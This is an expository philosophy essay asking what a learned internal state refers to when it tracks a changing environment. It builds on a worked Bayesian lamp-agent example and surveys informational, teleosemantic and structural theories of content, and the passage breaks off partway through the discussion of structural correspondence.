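# What a Learned Internal Representation Refers to When It Tracks Environmental Change

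## The question, its terms and a worked example

A learned internal representation is a state inside an animal, a person or a machine that experience has shaped and that stands for something. In rats, for example, certain neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation, fire when the rat reaches a particular spot. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes an artificial neural network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and developed a single unit whose activity followed the writer's sentiment. Few people doubt that such states change along with something outside them, or that this helps the rat find its way and the network predict the next character. People disagree about what the states refer to. The rat's neuron might stand for a place or only for the sights and smells the rat meets there,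 and the network's unit might stand for the writer's mood or for the sort of words likely to come next.

This question is easy to confuse with two others. One is whether an agent that follows the regularities of its surroundings thereby knows those surroundings. The other is whether predicting how the world changes differs from knowing what the world is. The literature is mostly in philosophy of mind, epistemology and philosophy of science, with some recent contributions from computer science.

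### The lamp agent

The whole problem arises even for a very simple agent. A switch controls a lamp and flips with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent sees neither the switch nor the lamp. Its sensor reads "bright" with probability 0.9 when the lamp is on and 0.2 when it is off, and otherwise reads "dark". The agent keeps one number, *m*, to track whether the lamp is on.

Let *m* start at 0.5 and let the first reading be bright. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the probability of "lamp on and reading bright" by the total probability of a bright reading:

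0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.818

The switch may flip before the next step, so the agent adjusts for this. The lamp will be on if it is on now and the switch doesn't flip, or if it is off now and the switch flips, so the probability that it will be on is 0.818 × 0.9 + 0.182 × 0.1 ≈ 0.755. The agent uses this probability to forecast the next reading. The chance of "bright" is 0.2 if the lamp is off and 0.7 higher if it is on, so the overall chance is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.755, or about 0.728. When the next reading arrives, the agent updates *m* from 0.755. A dark reading would lower it to about 0.278.

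This example illustrates most of the terms that the debate needs. The switch's position is a *hidden state*, a condition of the environment that affects what the agent observes but that the agent does not observe directly. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state of the environment, given the present state and the agent's action. Sutton and Barto, in *Partial Observability*, write it as T(s, a, s′). The lamp agent's actions don't move the switch, so here the function gives a probability of 0.9 that the switch stays where it is and 0.1 that it flips, whatever the agent does.

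An internal state *tracks* a condition outside it when the two reliably covary. The number *m* tracks the lamp quite well. An observer who treats any value above 0.5 as "on" will be right at least 85% of the time over the long run, since the latest reading alone is that accurate.

A *representation*, as the term is used here, has to stand for something and also guide what the agent does. So suppose the agent has a lever that delivers a food pellet whenever the lamp is on, and presses it when *m* is above 0.5. (The agent updates *m* from the sensor alone and ignores the pellets.) The *vehicle* is the physical state that holds the number, perhaps a charge in a circuit. The *referent* is the thing, property or condition that the representation stands for. The *content* is what the representation conveys about the referent, which determines what would make the representation correct or mistaken.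 A vehicle can have effects that its content does not explain. In *Representation and Mental Representation*, Rupert retells the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of an opera singer whose voice shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but it may have nothing to do with the shattering.

Authors use *world model* in two senses. Li and colleagues mean a representation of the world's current state that a simple function can read off from the internal activity, and they deliberately leave out the effects of actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as a predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that evolution depends on what the agent does. In the lamp agent, *m* roughly fits Li and colleagues' definition, and the update rule, with its built-in flip rate of 0.1, fits the survey's. The difference matters because an agent could estimate the current state well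 but predict poorly how it will change.

### What the number could be about

The lamp is the obvious answer only because the description of the example began with a lamp. The lamp agent belongs to the theory of partially observable Markov decision processes, for which *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) is a standard source. In that theory, the designer first writes down the hidden states and then defines the agent's beliefs over them. A state that an animal or a network has learned has no such label, and several labels fit *m* equally well. The table below assumes that the sensor's errors arise inside the sensor, so that light from the lamp reaches it whenever the lamp is on.

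| What *m* might be about | Its probability, computed from *m* | Value after the first bright reading |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp is on now | *m* | 0.818 |
| The switch is at "on" now | *m* | 0.818 |
| Light is reaching the sensor now | *m* | 0.818 |
| Pressing the lever now would bring a pellet | *m* | 0.818 |
| The lamp will be on at the next step | 0.1 + 0.8*m* | 0.755 |
| The next reading will be bright | 0.27 + 0.56*m* | 0.728 |

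Each formula in the middle column is one-to-one, so different values of *m* always give different probabilities. An agent that stored 0.728 instead of 0.818, with its update rule adjusted to match, would make the same forecasts and press the lever at the same moments. The accuracy of those forecasts therefore gives no reason to prefer "the lamp is on" to "the next reading will be bright" as an interpretation of the stored number.

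The candidates differ in what would count as a mistake. Suppose a prankster unplugs the lamp and shines a torch at the sensor, switching it on and off with the same probabilities. The forecasts stay as good as before. If *m* is about the lamp, the agent is now wrong whenever *m* is high, but if *m* is about the next reading, nothing has gone wrong. Philosophers describe part of this contrast by calling conditions at the sensors, such as the light, *proximal*, and the things in the world that cause them, such as the lamp and the switch, *distal*. *Indeterminacy* arises when the facts a theory appeals to fit several incompatible referents equally well. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga counts it among the most prominent objections to theories that try to explain content in scientific terms.

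The point applies to more than lamps. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) define exactly when a physical system's states can be interpreted as beliefs. An interpretation assigns each internal state a probability distribution over some hidden variable and includes a model of how that variable produces the inputs. It is consistent if the states change under each input as Bayes' rule requires. One of their machines counts how often each of two inputs occurs. An observer can interpret it as estimating the bias of a coin that might have any bias. They also suggest that the same machine can be interpreted as working out which of only two possible biases the coin has. The machine's dynamics alone cannot determine which interpretation is correct, though Virgo et al. leave open that a designer's intention or a history of natural selection might.

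Their definition also makes no reference to the actual environment, so a system's beliefs can be consistent but false. If the lamp agent is moved to a room where the switch flips half the time, past readings no longer help predict the next one, and the true chance of a bright reading is always 0.55. Yet after a first bright reading, the agent will still forecast 0.728. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) later concluded in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that beliefs of this kind belong to the observer as much as to the agent, although the patterns in the dynamics that permit an interpretation are real.

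A separate difficulty is that the observations may fit more than one hidden structure. *Identifiability* is the extent to which observations, even unlimited ones, single out one structure among its rivals. Indeterminacy would remain for the lamp agent even if it had the flip rate and the sensor's error rates exactly right.

### Three questions that come apart

Settling what *m* refers to does not settle whether the agent knows that the lamp is on, because a true representation is not generally enough for knowledge. Suppose *m* is about the lamp, and a power surge sets *m* to 0.99 when the lamp happens to be on. The agent is then right by luck, and most philosophers would hesitate to call that knowledge. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability*, their survey of concepts of representation, that in philosophical accounts of knowledge it generally also matters how the agent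 came by its representation, and whether that process provides justification or reflects some intellectual virtue.

The remaining question is whether the agent knows only a pattern of change. Everything the lamp agent has learned fits into three numbers: a flip rate of 0.1 and the sensor's two rates, 0.9 and 0.2. None of them describes filaments or electricity. The same agent would work equally well for a valve that opens and closes at the same rate, monitored by a pressure gauge with the same error rates as the light sensor. Someone could accept that *m* refers to the lamp and that the agent knows the lamp is probably on, yet still think the agent has no idea what a lamp is. Someone else could reply that there is nothing more to understand about a lamp than further patterns of the same kind.

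### Signs and small-scale models

Hermann von Helmholtz, the German physicist and physiologist, presented a version of this last thought in *The Facts in Perception*, a lecture he gave in Berlin in 1878. The eye senses as light the same vibrations that the skin senses as heat, and pressure on the eyeball produces a sensation of light where there is none. How a sensation feels therefore depends heavily on the nerve that carries it. Helmholtz concluded that a sensation is a sign of its cause and not an image of it. An image has to resemble its object, as a statue shares the shape of its subject, but he required of a sign only that like objects, acting in like circumstances, produce like signs. A difference between signs therefore points to a difference between causes, but different causes can also produce the same sign. In his example, red mixed with greenish blue looks the same white as yellow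 mixed with ultramarine.

Helmholtz thought we could still learn a great deal about the world from such signs. If a berry develops red pigment and sugar together as it ripens, then red and sweet will occur together in sensation. The signs resemble nothing in the berry, but their order reproduces an order in the berry, so they give us an image of the law by which things happen. "What we perceive directly is only this law," he said. Claims about an enduring substance behind the law always remain open to revision, as physicists had found when heat turned out to be a form of motion. He also conceded that nobody could refute an idealist who took life for a dream, and he defended the belief in an external material world only as an excellent hypothesis. Unlike the lamp agent, Helmholtz's perceiver can test whether appearances change as expected, because every voluntary movement is a small experiment.

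Kenneth Craik, a British psychologist, set the sceptical worry aside at the start and asked what sort of mechanism could predict events. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he proposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, and can try out alternatives on the model before it acts. He defined a model as a physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the time. Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys on levers, adds up oscillations of different frequencies to produce a curve that closely follows the water level, even though the machine looks nothing like the sea. The pulleys and the tide have what is now usually called *structural correspondence*, a mapping from internal states to outside things under which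 relations among the states match relations among the things.

Craik divided prediction into three steps, and the lamp agent performs all of them. It translates an outside process into symbols (the reading), derives further symbols from these (the update of *m*), and translates the result back by checking it against events (the next reading). Craik also warned that a symbol or neural pattern is liable to mislead if it represents two distinct types of thing. This is close to the problem with *m*, and his definition of a model does not obviously solve it. He observed that a pool emptying and an electrified cat's fur losing its charge are parallel processes. By his definition, a working model of one would therefore also be a working model of the other.

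### One word, several uses

Some of the disagreement about what states like *m* represent is about what the word "representation" means. Baker and colleagues, from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, sorted uses of the word into three levels, without treating any level as better than another.

At the first level, a state represents whatever it carries information about. This usage is common in machine learning, where any hidden layer of a network represents its input. It is so permissive that a person's heart rate represents their excitement. On this usage *m* represents the lamp, the switch, the light and the next reading all at once, so there is no question of which one it really represents. The usage also does not allow for misrepresentation. Someone wearing prism glasses reaches to the wrong side of a cup, but their visual system may carry just as much information about the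 cup's position as anyone else's.

The second level requires the information to be usable, meaning that it is relevant to some goal and in a format that another part of the system could use. Neuroscientists work at this level when they test whether a simple decoder can recover information such as an object's category from recorded brain activity. Error becomes possible at this level, relative to a task that the researcher has to choose. The lamp agent's task could fairly be described as either "find out whether the lamp is on" or "get pellets".

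At the third level, the system must use the state. Many philosophers require this, as do neuroscientists who intervene on brain activity to see whether behaviour changes. The lamp agent passes this test, because artificially raising *m* makes it press the lever. But the test shows only that *m* affects the pressing. Pressing is the right response to both "the lamp is on" and "there is food available", so the test can't determine which of these *m* represents. The survey reports the same impasse over the frog's brain, where decades of work on the cells that trigger a strike at prey have not settled whether those cells represent "frog food" or "small moving objects".

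Researchers do not keep to one level either. At a 2024 neuroscience conference, the group asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they think about representation and the level at which they publish. Answers varied widely. Some people placed their thinking at a higher level than their publications, and nobody placed it lower. The poll was informal and small, but it is consistent with the suspicion that researchers who write "this unit represents the lamp" often mean more than their experiments could show.

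The philosophical views at issue try to say what, if anything, fixes the referent of a state like *m*. One holds that the state refers to what it tracks, or to what selection or learning shaped it to track, so *m* would probably be about the lamp or the food. On a view closer to Craik's, an internal model refers to whatever shares its structure. A third view treats concepts as predictions of the agent's own experience, so *m* is about the next reading, and the lamp is a convenient way to organise such predictions. The most sceptical view is that tracking alone does not make a state refer to anything, and that *m* is a useful cause of lever-pressing that observers choose to describe as a belief.

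## The view that a state refers to what it tracks or was selected to track

On the simplest theory of reference, a state refers to what it tracks. Certain neurons in a dragonfly, for example, fire only when a small target, a degree or two across, moves in a particular direction through a particular part of its visual field. When they fire, the dragonfly swerves to intercept the target, and Artiga reports that it catches its prey about 95% of the time. It would be hard to explain this success without mentioning that the neurons tend to fire when prey is there. On this theory, the neurons refer to prey because they track it, just as the lamp agent's number *m* refers to the lamp because it tracks the lamp.

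This theory has several strengths. Covariation is a physical relation that holds whether or not anyone interprets it, so the theory does not explain one kind of content by presupposing another. (Philosophers call such theories *naturalistic*.) It doesn't require a language, so it applies to insects and machines as easily as to people. It fits the practice of neuroscientists, who find out what a cell represents largely by finding out what makes it fire. It also connects reference with usefulness, because if *m* did not vary with the lamp, or with something correlated with it, pressing the lever when *m* is high would bring pellets no more often than pressing at random.

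### Measuring what a state tracks

Dretske gave the idea a precise form in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A signal carries the information that *s* is *F* when the probability that *s* is *F* is 1 given the signal and the receiver's background knowledge, but less than 1 given the background knowledge alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Dretske later left background knowledge out of his account of the simplest representations, because knowledge already has content, and required only that the probability be 1 while certain background conditions hold. The connection between the signal and what it indicates need not be a law of nature. A ringing doorbell carries the information that someone is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells in that neighbourhood. It would stop carrying that information if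 squirrels began to ring them too.

Dretske had reasons for insisting on certainty. If a probability of 0.95 were enough, a signal could carry the information that the lamp is on and the information that the door is open without carrying the information that both are true, because the probability of both might be only 0.9.

But real sensors make errors. The lamp agent's sensor sometimes reads "bright" when the lamp is off, so no value of *m* makes it certain that the lamp is on. After the first reading, the value 0.818 guarantees only that the reading was bright. By the strict definition, *m* therefore carries information about the reading and none about the lamp. The theory was meant to give the opposite result. Dretske could add "the sensor is working properly" to the background conditions, but he would then have to define working properly without appealing to what the signal is supposed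 to mean. A looser definition could say that a signal indicates anything it makes more probable, but this would bring back the permissive usage, on which *m* represents every candidate at once.

A graded measure might do better than either. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, start from mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They write E for the state of the environment, M for the agent's internal states and S for the states of its sensors, and define the amount of representation as

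R = I(E:M) − I(E:M:S)

where I(E:M) is the information that the internal states share with the environment and I(E:M:S) is the part of it that the sensors share too. R is thus what the internal states reveal about the world to someone who can already see the sensors. The subtraction excludes devices such as a digital camera, whose internal state covaries beautifully with the scene but only copies what came through the lens. For the lamp agent, R is zero after the first reading, because *m* then adds nothing to the reading. After the second reading *m* also preserves a trace of the first, and R rises to about 0.13 bits.

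Marstaller and colleagues then asked whether evolution would produce states with high R. Their simulated agents lived on the bottom row of a 20 × 20 grid while blocks fell diagonally towards them, one at a time. An agent had to catch blocks two units wide and avoid blocks four units wide. It had four upward-looking sensors with a blind gap in the middle. Only three of the eight sensor patterns revealed the block's size, so the agent had to compare readings from at least two moments. A selection program favoured controllers that made more correct decisions across all 80 starting conditions, and introduced random mutations. The program ran 200 times for each of two controller designs, with 10,000 generations per run. One design was an artificial neural network and the other was a "Markov brain", a network of logic gates.

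Average R rose over the generations in both designs. By the end, 18 of the 200 Markov brains made no mistakes, while the best neural network got 77 of its 80 decisions right. R correlated with performance among the finished Markov brains (0.55), but not significantly among the finished neural networks (−0.10). The paper's conclusion that R increases with fitness "independently of the system used" therefore describes the course of evolution better than the differences between finished networks.

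The experiment is decent evidence that selection favours tracking when a task needs memory, but it provides little evidence about reference. The researchers chose in advance which features of the world to measure, such as the block's size and direction, and they acknowledge that the choice reflects their own view of what matters. Any two features that always occur together get the same score, so R is the same for the lamp as for the switch. The internal states also shared more information with the world two steps earlier than with the present world. If a state referred to whatever it shared the most information with, these agents' states would refer to the recent past, even though the agents used them to guide the next move. And since R is an average over many situations, it does not identify when an agent is mistaken.

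### Lamp or torch?

The main difficulty for any theory of this kind is explaining how a state can be mistaken. The prankster's torch raises *m* even though the lamp is unplugged. If a state refers to whatever causes it, then a high *m* means "lamp or torch", and the agent is right. The same reasoning would make every apparent error correct. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or". The problem also arises when there is no error. If a friend's talk about his childhood dog reminds you of your childhood cat, the talk causes your thought, but the thought does not mean "cat or talk of dogs".

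Dretske answered in 1981 by counting only the causes at work while the agent is learning. For example, a teacher corrects a child learning the concept of a robin until the child applies it only to robins. The information the state carries at the end of this period becomes its content, and if anything else sets it off later, that is an error. On this proposal, if a lamp agent learned in a room without torches, its state means "lamp", and the agent mistakes the torch for a lamp.

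Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that nothing marks where learning stops and mere use begins, and that the proposal does not apply to concepts that people do not learn. His more serious objection was that the information a signal carries depends on what could have produced it, not only on what did. If someone had shone a torch at the sensor during training, *m* would have risen then too. So the state carried only the information "lamp or torch", even though there was no torch in the room.

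Fodor's own solution, *asymmetric dependence*, makes no use of history. Suppose horses cause thoughts with the concept *horse*, and cows seen on a dark night sometimes do too. Cows cause these thoughts only because they look like horses, so if horses didn't cause them, cows wouldn't either. The reverse isn't true, because with better eyesight you would stop mistaking cows for horses but still recognise horses. The concept means *horse* because its other causal connections depend on its connection to horses, and that connection does not depend on them.

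By Fodor's test, *m* ought to refer to the light at the sensor rather than the lamp, which is an awkward result for the lamp agent. The lamp and the torch both affect *m* through that light, and both would stop affecting it if the sensor stopped responding to light, so neither's effect depends on the other's. But the lamp affects *m* only because light does, while light would still affect *m* if the lamp were broken. The theory does better with people, who can recognise a horse by its shape, sound or smell, so there is no single condition at the senses that the concept could refer to instead. Even there, Fodor's causal laws apply to an "intact" perceiver, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this seems to rely on a notion of proper functioning.

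### Adding a function

A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it has stopped. It also makes a thumping sound, but thumping is not its function. The usual explanation is historical: hearts exist today because ancestral hearts pumped blood, and the thumping did not help the animals survive. *Teleosemantics* is the family of theories that use functions of this sort to explain content. If a state has the function of indicating a lamp, it can fail to perform that function, just as a heart can, and the torch counts as a case of such failure. Most of these theories count learning as a source of functions alongside natural selection.

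Dretske took this route himself in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), where he described how reward can recruit an internal indicator. Suppose *m* goes up and down with the lamp but at first controls nothing. The agent presses the lever at random, and the pellets strengthen the connection between a high *m* and a press. The connection now exists because of what *m* indicated. Dretske proposes that *m* has thereby acquired the function of indicating that condition, and so represents it.

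He had already seen a problem, which he illustrated in 1986 with marine bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that align with the earth's field and direct them down to mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. That looks like a mistake about where the oxygen is, but the magnets could just as well have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. Because the bacteria find low oxygen by finding magnetic north, selection for finding low oxygen was also selection for finding magnetic north.

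Dretske suggested that a creature represents the distal condition only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. If the lamp agent is given a thermometer and learns that warmth also goes with pellets, *m* no longer has the function of indicating light alone. It could still have the function of indicating "light or warmth", but if the agent can always add another cue, this list is never complete, and the lamp is what the cues have in common. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so the list is eventually complete. The requirement also implies that an animal with inborn senses, and no ability to add new ones, sees nothing beyond its own retina, which is hard to believe. By 1988 Dretske appeared to have dropped the requirement for content in general, but he still held that only learning produces the kind of content that explains behaviour.

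### The frog and the pellet

Much of the later debate concerns the frog. Its visual system responds to small, dark, moving objects, and it shoots out its tongue at them. In a pond these objects are often flies, which the frog eats. But a frog will also snap at an air-gun pellet, and the question is whether it has then made a mistake and, if so, about what.

Ruth Millikan determines what a signal represents by looking at the system that uses it. On her theory, a representation always stands between a producer and a consumer that selection or learning has fitted to each other. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, for example, other beavers dive for cover. Millikan holds that the slap means danger, because danger had to be present on the past occasions when diving helped beavers survive. The slap doesn't have to be a reliable sign of danger, since the benefit of escaping a few real dangers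 can outweigh many false alarms. This is an advantage over Dretske's strict notion of information. In the frog, the consumer is the mechanism that controls the tongue, and the same method gives the content "there is food here". Millikan also has a natural explanation of why this content is distal, since frogs are nourished by the food itself and not by light or a retinal image.

Karen Neander bases a state's content on what the system that produces it was selected to respond to. A frog's visual system cannot respond to nutritional value because it cannot detect it, and selection cannot favour an ability that no ancestor had. Selection could favour the ability to respond to small, dark, moving things, so Neander takes the content to be something small, dark and moving. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet is not in error. She thinks this is the right result, because the frog's eyes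 and brain are doing what they evolved to do. Errors still occur, as when a frog with damage to its thalamus, a relay station in the brain, snaps at an experimenter's hand.

Since light from the object also causes the response, Neander needs a further condition to exclude the light as the content. She points out that responding to the light was a means of responding to the object, not the reverse. Several critics doubt that this condition fits with the rest of her theory. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, considers the risk that the theory assigns contents too close to the eye to be Neander's main unsolved problem.

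Others have proposed something in between. Nicholas Agar includes every property that helped to explain the selection of the mechanism, which gives "small, dark, moving food". Manolo Martínez chooses the natural kind that holds these properties together. Assuming that the frog's ancestors lived mostly on flies, this gives roughly "fly", a result that Artiga also favours. The proposals differ over cases like these:

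| What the frog's state might mean | Snapping at a pellet | Snapping at a small, dark, edible beetle | Defended by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, dark, moving thing | Correct | Correct | Neander |
| Fly | Mistaken | Mistaken | Martínez, Artiga |
| Food | Mistaken | Correct | Millikan |
| Small, dark, moving food | Mistaken | Correct | Agar |

Martínez, as reported by Bergman, describes the choice in terms of how likely the state is to be true when it occurs and how valuable a true state is to the frog. Contents such as "small, dark, moving thing" maximize the likelihood of truth, while contents such as "food" maximize the value. A theory has to trade one against the other, and the idea of a function alone does not determine how.

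Eating a fly helped a frog to reproduce only if the fly was not infected and no crow was standing nearby. If the content of the frog's state includes everything that past success required, the state seems to mean something absurdly long about healthy flies and absent crows. Millikan replies that the system that produces the state must also be able to pick up signs of a condition for it to be part of the content, and that no pattern at the frog's eye indicates that a fly is healthy, though Martínez disputes this.

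Paul Pietroski invented the kimu to press a related objection. Kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the red sunrise, and this happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it helps them avoid the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the brain state therefore means "no snorf here" and the kimu have no representation of red, even though they would run into a crowd of snorf carrying a red flag.

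Millikan accepts this consequence. She says that a state need not represent what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could never think that there is food in some direction, since nobody can see nutritiousness. Pietroski's story still seems to favour Neander, at least for perception. The disagreement may partly be about what content is for. A later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* says that attributing a desire to avoid predators might better serve the everyday purpose of making sense of behaviour, and contrasts this with the scientific purpose of explaining how a visual system works. Theories of vision generally assume that the brain represents an object's surface features before anything deeper, and Neander's contents fit that order.

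### What the lamp agent was trained for

Nicholas Shea's version is the easiest to apply to a learned state like *m*. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) he starts from *task functions*, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. Natural selection, learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival must also have stabilised the outcome, unless the system was deliberately designed to produce it. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails the robustness condition, while one that also responds to a change in the light barely passes. The content of an internal state then depends on which of its relations to the world helps to explain how the system achieved the outcome. Shea doesn't need to divide the system into a producer and a consumer,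 which is useful for brains and networks that have no clean division.

Consider three agents with identical circuits, in rooms with identical lamps and switches. In each room *m* goes through the same values in response to the same readings, and only the feedback differs:

- One agent keeps a record of the electricity that the lamp uses, and the feedback comes from the power company's bill. It succeeded in training because *m* went along with the lamp's being on.
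- Another agent closes a shutter over a photographic film next to the sensor, and the feedback is whether the film stays unexposed. It succeeded because *m* went along with the arrival of light, from whatever source.
- The last agent presses the lever for pellets. It succeeded because *m* went along with the availability of food.

Now the prankster unplugs each lamp and uses the torch instead. The first agent records electricity use when there was none, so it is mistaken. The second closes the shutter when it should, so it is right. The third presses a lever and gets nothing. If instead the lamp is on but the pellet dispenser is empty, the third agent is arguably mistaken and the others are not.

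This is the best argument for bringing in functions. Virgo and colleagues left open the possibility that a machine's history might settle what its dynamics cannot. Here the dynamics are the same in all three rooms, but what counts as an error differs because the histories differ. The disjunction problem is also much weaker here, because although the torch causes a high *m* in the first room, it never helped that agent to match the bill.

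The answer is less clear when the feedback is about the sensor. Suppose the agent learns only by comparing its forecast with the next reading. Training then stabilises accurate forecasts, which suggests that *m* is about readings. But the forecasts are accurate because *m* tracks the lamp, which suggests that *m* is about the lamp. Training language models to predict text raises the same question on a much larger scale.

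### Too many candidates

Even the pellet agent raises a problem like the frog's. The lever delivered food because the lamp was on, and the food rewarded the press. Both facts help explain why the agent learned what it did, so both seem equally good candidates for the content of *m*.

Fodor argued that selection could not distinguish between properties that always occur together, such as being a fly and being a small, dark, moving thing in a pond where the flies are the only such things. The standard reply is that selection is a causal process, and two properties can occur together while only one contributes to selection. The heart both pumps and thumps, for example, but only the pumping helped it to be selected. That reply is sound, but it doesn't help when both properties contribute. In Neander's example, a change in an antelope's haemoglobin increased oxygen uptake, which let the animals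 graze on higher ground, which improved their diet and their chances of having offspring. All of these effects helped the change to spread, and they are steps in one process rather than competing explanations.

Artiga divides the problem into horizontal and vertical indeterminacy. Horizontal indeterminacy is about which point on the causal path the state refers to, such as the mosquito or the pattern of light it throws on the dragonfly's retina. He thinks that Millikan's focus on the consumer solves this, because the mechanism that catches the mosquito needs a mosquito, not a pattern of light. Vertical indeterminacy is about which of the mosquito's many properties the state refers to, such as being small, flying, being nutritious, or not being poisonous. The consumer's success depended on all of these, so we can't choose between them by looking at the consumer.

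His solution is to take the properties that a minimal explanation of the consumer's past success has to mention and check, for each pair, whether one explains the presence of the other. Being a mosquito explains why the thing is small, has wings and is nutritious, but being small does not explain why it is nutritious. The content is the property that best explains why the others occur together, and explaining more of them counts in a property's favour. For honeybees that collect water to cool the nest, the content is therefore water rather than "liquid" or "thing that cools when it evaporates", which agrees with how biologists describe the behaviour.

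The procedure improves on listing every useful property, but it does not always select a single one. Dragonflies also eat aphids and leafhoppers, and Artiga accepts that the content is then "slightly disjunctive", something like "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper". For the lamp agent, the procedure selects "the lamp is on" over "food is available", since the lamp's state explains the food and not the reverse. But the position of the switch explains both. Whether the procedure selects the switch instead depends on whether a minimal explanation of the agent's success has to mention it, and it is not obvious how to decide that without already having a view about what *m* represents.

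Bergman argues that we should stop looking for a single correct answer because some representations have indeterminate content, in roughly the way that it may be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. His main evidence is that philosophers cannot agree on a theory of the frog case, or even on which answer a good theory should give, which is what you would expect if there were no unique answer. This is suggestive, but people also disagree about plenty of questions that have answers, and philosophers may disagree here because they want a notion of content for different purposes. Artiga objects that the indeterminacy would extend to many of the states that cognitive science studies below the level of conscious thought, and that scientists do not treat those states as having several contents at once.

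Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, concludes that vagueness is most likely a different phenomenon from semantic indeterminacy, so he can no longer defend indeterminate theories by comparison with baldness. He proposes to judge them by the same standards as any other theories. They should account for the contents that people attribute to representations and for the purposes of those attributions, which include allowing for error, making sense of behaviour and explaining why states carry information.

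By these standards, a little indeterminacy is not a serious problem for *m*. Suppose that its candidate contents are "the lamp is on" and "food is available". When the lamp is off and there is no food, a high *m* is wrong on either reading. Pressing the lever makes sense on either reading, and *m* correlates with both conditions. The indeterminacy matters only in odd cases, such as a lit lamp with an empty dispenser, where there is no fact about whether the agent has made a mistake. The two candidates also exclude nearly everything else *m* might refer to, including the torch.

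Human beliefs seem more definite than this, and Bergman argues that they avoid the indeterminacy because they take part in inference. A person can judge that something is small, dark and moving but is not food, while a frog, as far as anyone knows, cannot.

### A duplicate without a history

If functions come from history, something without a history has no functions. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical replica of himself formed by a chance collision of particles. Swampman walks and talks like Davidson, but on most versions of teleosemantics he has no beliefs, perceives nothing and means nothing by what he says. Many people regard this result as a refutation of teleosemantics.

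Some replies try to weaken the intuition. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of his old car, a Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" does not move with the amount of petrol in the tank. Nobody built the gauge to measure anything, so it isn't broken, even though it looks as if it is. If the appearance of design misleads us about the car, it may mislead us about Swampman. But Swampman, unlike the car, may well be conscious, which weakens the comparison. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that already looks like a state with content. Dretske tied consciousness to history too, and accepted that Swampman would have no conscious experience. Neander and David Papineau deny that conscious experience has to involve content.

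Millikan and Neander also argue that intuition is the wrong test. People in 1700 could easily imagine water that was not H₂O, which is impossible because water is H₂O. Swampman's beliefs might likewise be easy to imagine but impossible, if belief turns out to be a historical kind, as biological species are. Papineau makes the weaker claim that teleosemantics is only about what content is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that a theory cannot claim to say what content consists in while admitting that content could exist without that, and Papineau's version does seem to give up too much.

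Functions can also be defined without history. On Bence Nanay's account, a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness if the trait did it. Swampman's eyes then have functions as soon as he exists. Critics have attacked this definition heavily, but defining functions without history appeals to anyone who cannot believe that Swampman's mind is empty.

Lightning could likewise turn a heap of components into a perfect duplicate of the lamp agent that learned to press for pellets. (A factory copy would be different, because the copying would give it a history.) The duplicate updates its number correctly and gets its pellets, but on Dretske's and Millikan's accounts its number doesn't yet refer to anything. On Shea's account it may soon do so, because feedback from the first pellets can begin to stabilise the pressing, as can any contribution the pellets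 make to keeping the agent going. Still, the first press succeeds as often as the hundredth, apparently because *m* correlates with the lamp in both cases, so it is odd that only the hundredth should result from representing anything. If the number is to refer to the lamp from the start, its reference has to depend on something the duplicate already has, such as its present causal connections or the way its internal states are organised.

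## The view that internal models refer by sharing the world's structure

On one view, a set of internal states is about some part of the world because the two share a structure, as a street map shares one with a town. If so, a duplicate of a learned agent could have states that refer even though it has none of the agent's history, because its internal organisation is exactly the same. Similarly, cracks in a dried-up pond might happen to form a street map that fits some towns better than others, and someone could check the fit without knowing where the cracks came from.

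The lamp agent's number *m* is too simple to show how this works, because the only relation among its values is that some are higher than others. A better example is an agent that finds its way around a house. The house has four rooms in a row (kitchen, hall, study, bedroom), with a door between each room and the next. The agent has four internal states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Links join *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *d*, and activity can spread along a link in either direction.

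To make the idea of structural correspondence exact, let *f* be the mapping from states to things, L the relation among the states and D the relation among the things. The mapping preserves the relation if, for every pair of states *x* and *y*,

L(*x*, *y*) if and only if D(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*))

In the example, L is "has a link to" and D is "has a door to". The mapping takes *a* to the kitchen, *b* to the hall, *c* to the study and *d* to the bedroom. Of the six pairs of states, three are linked, and these are exactly the three whose matching rooms have a door between them. The correspondence is therefore perfect, even though links don't resemble doors.

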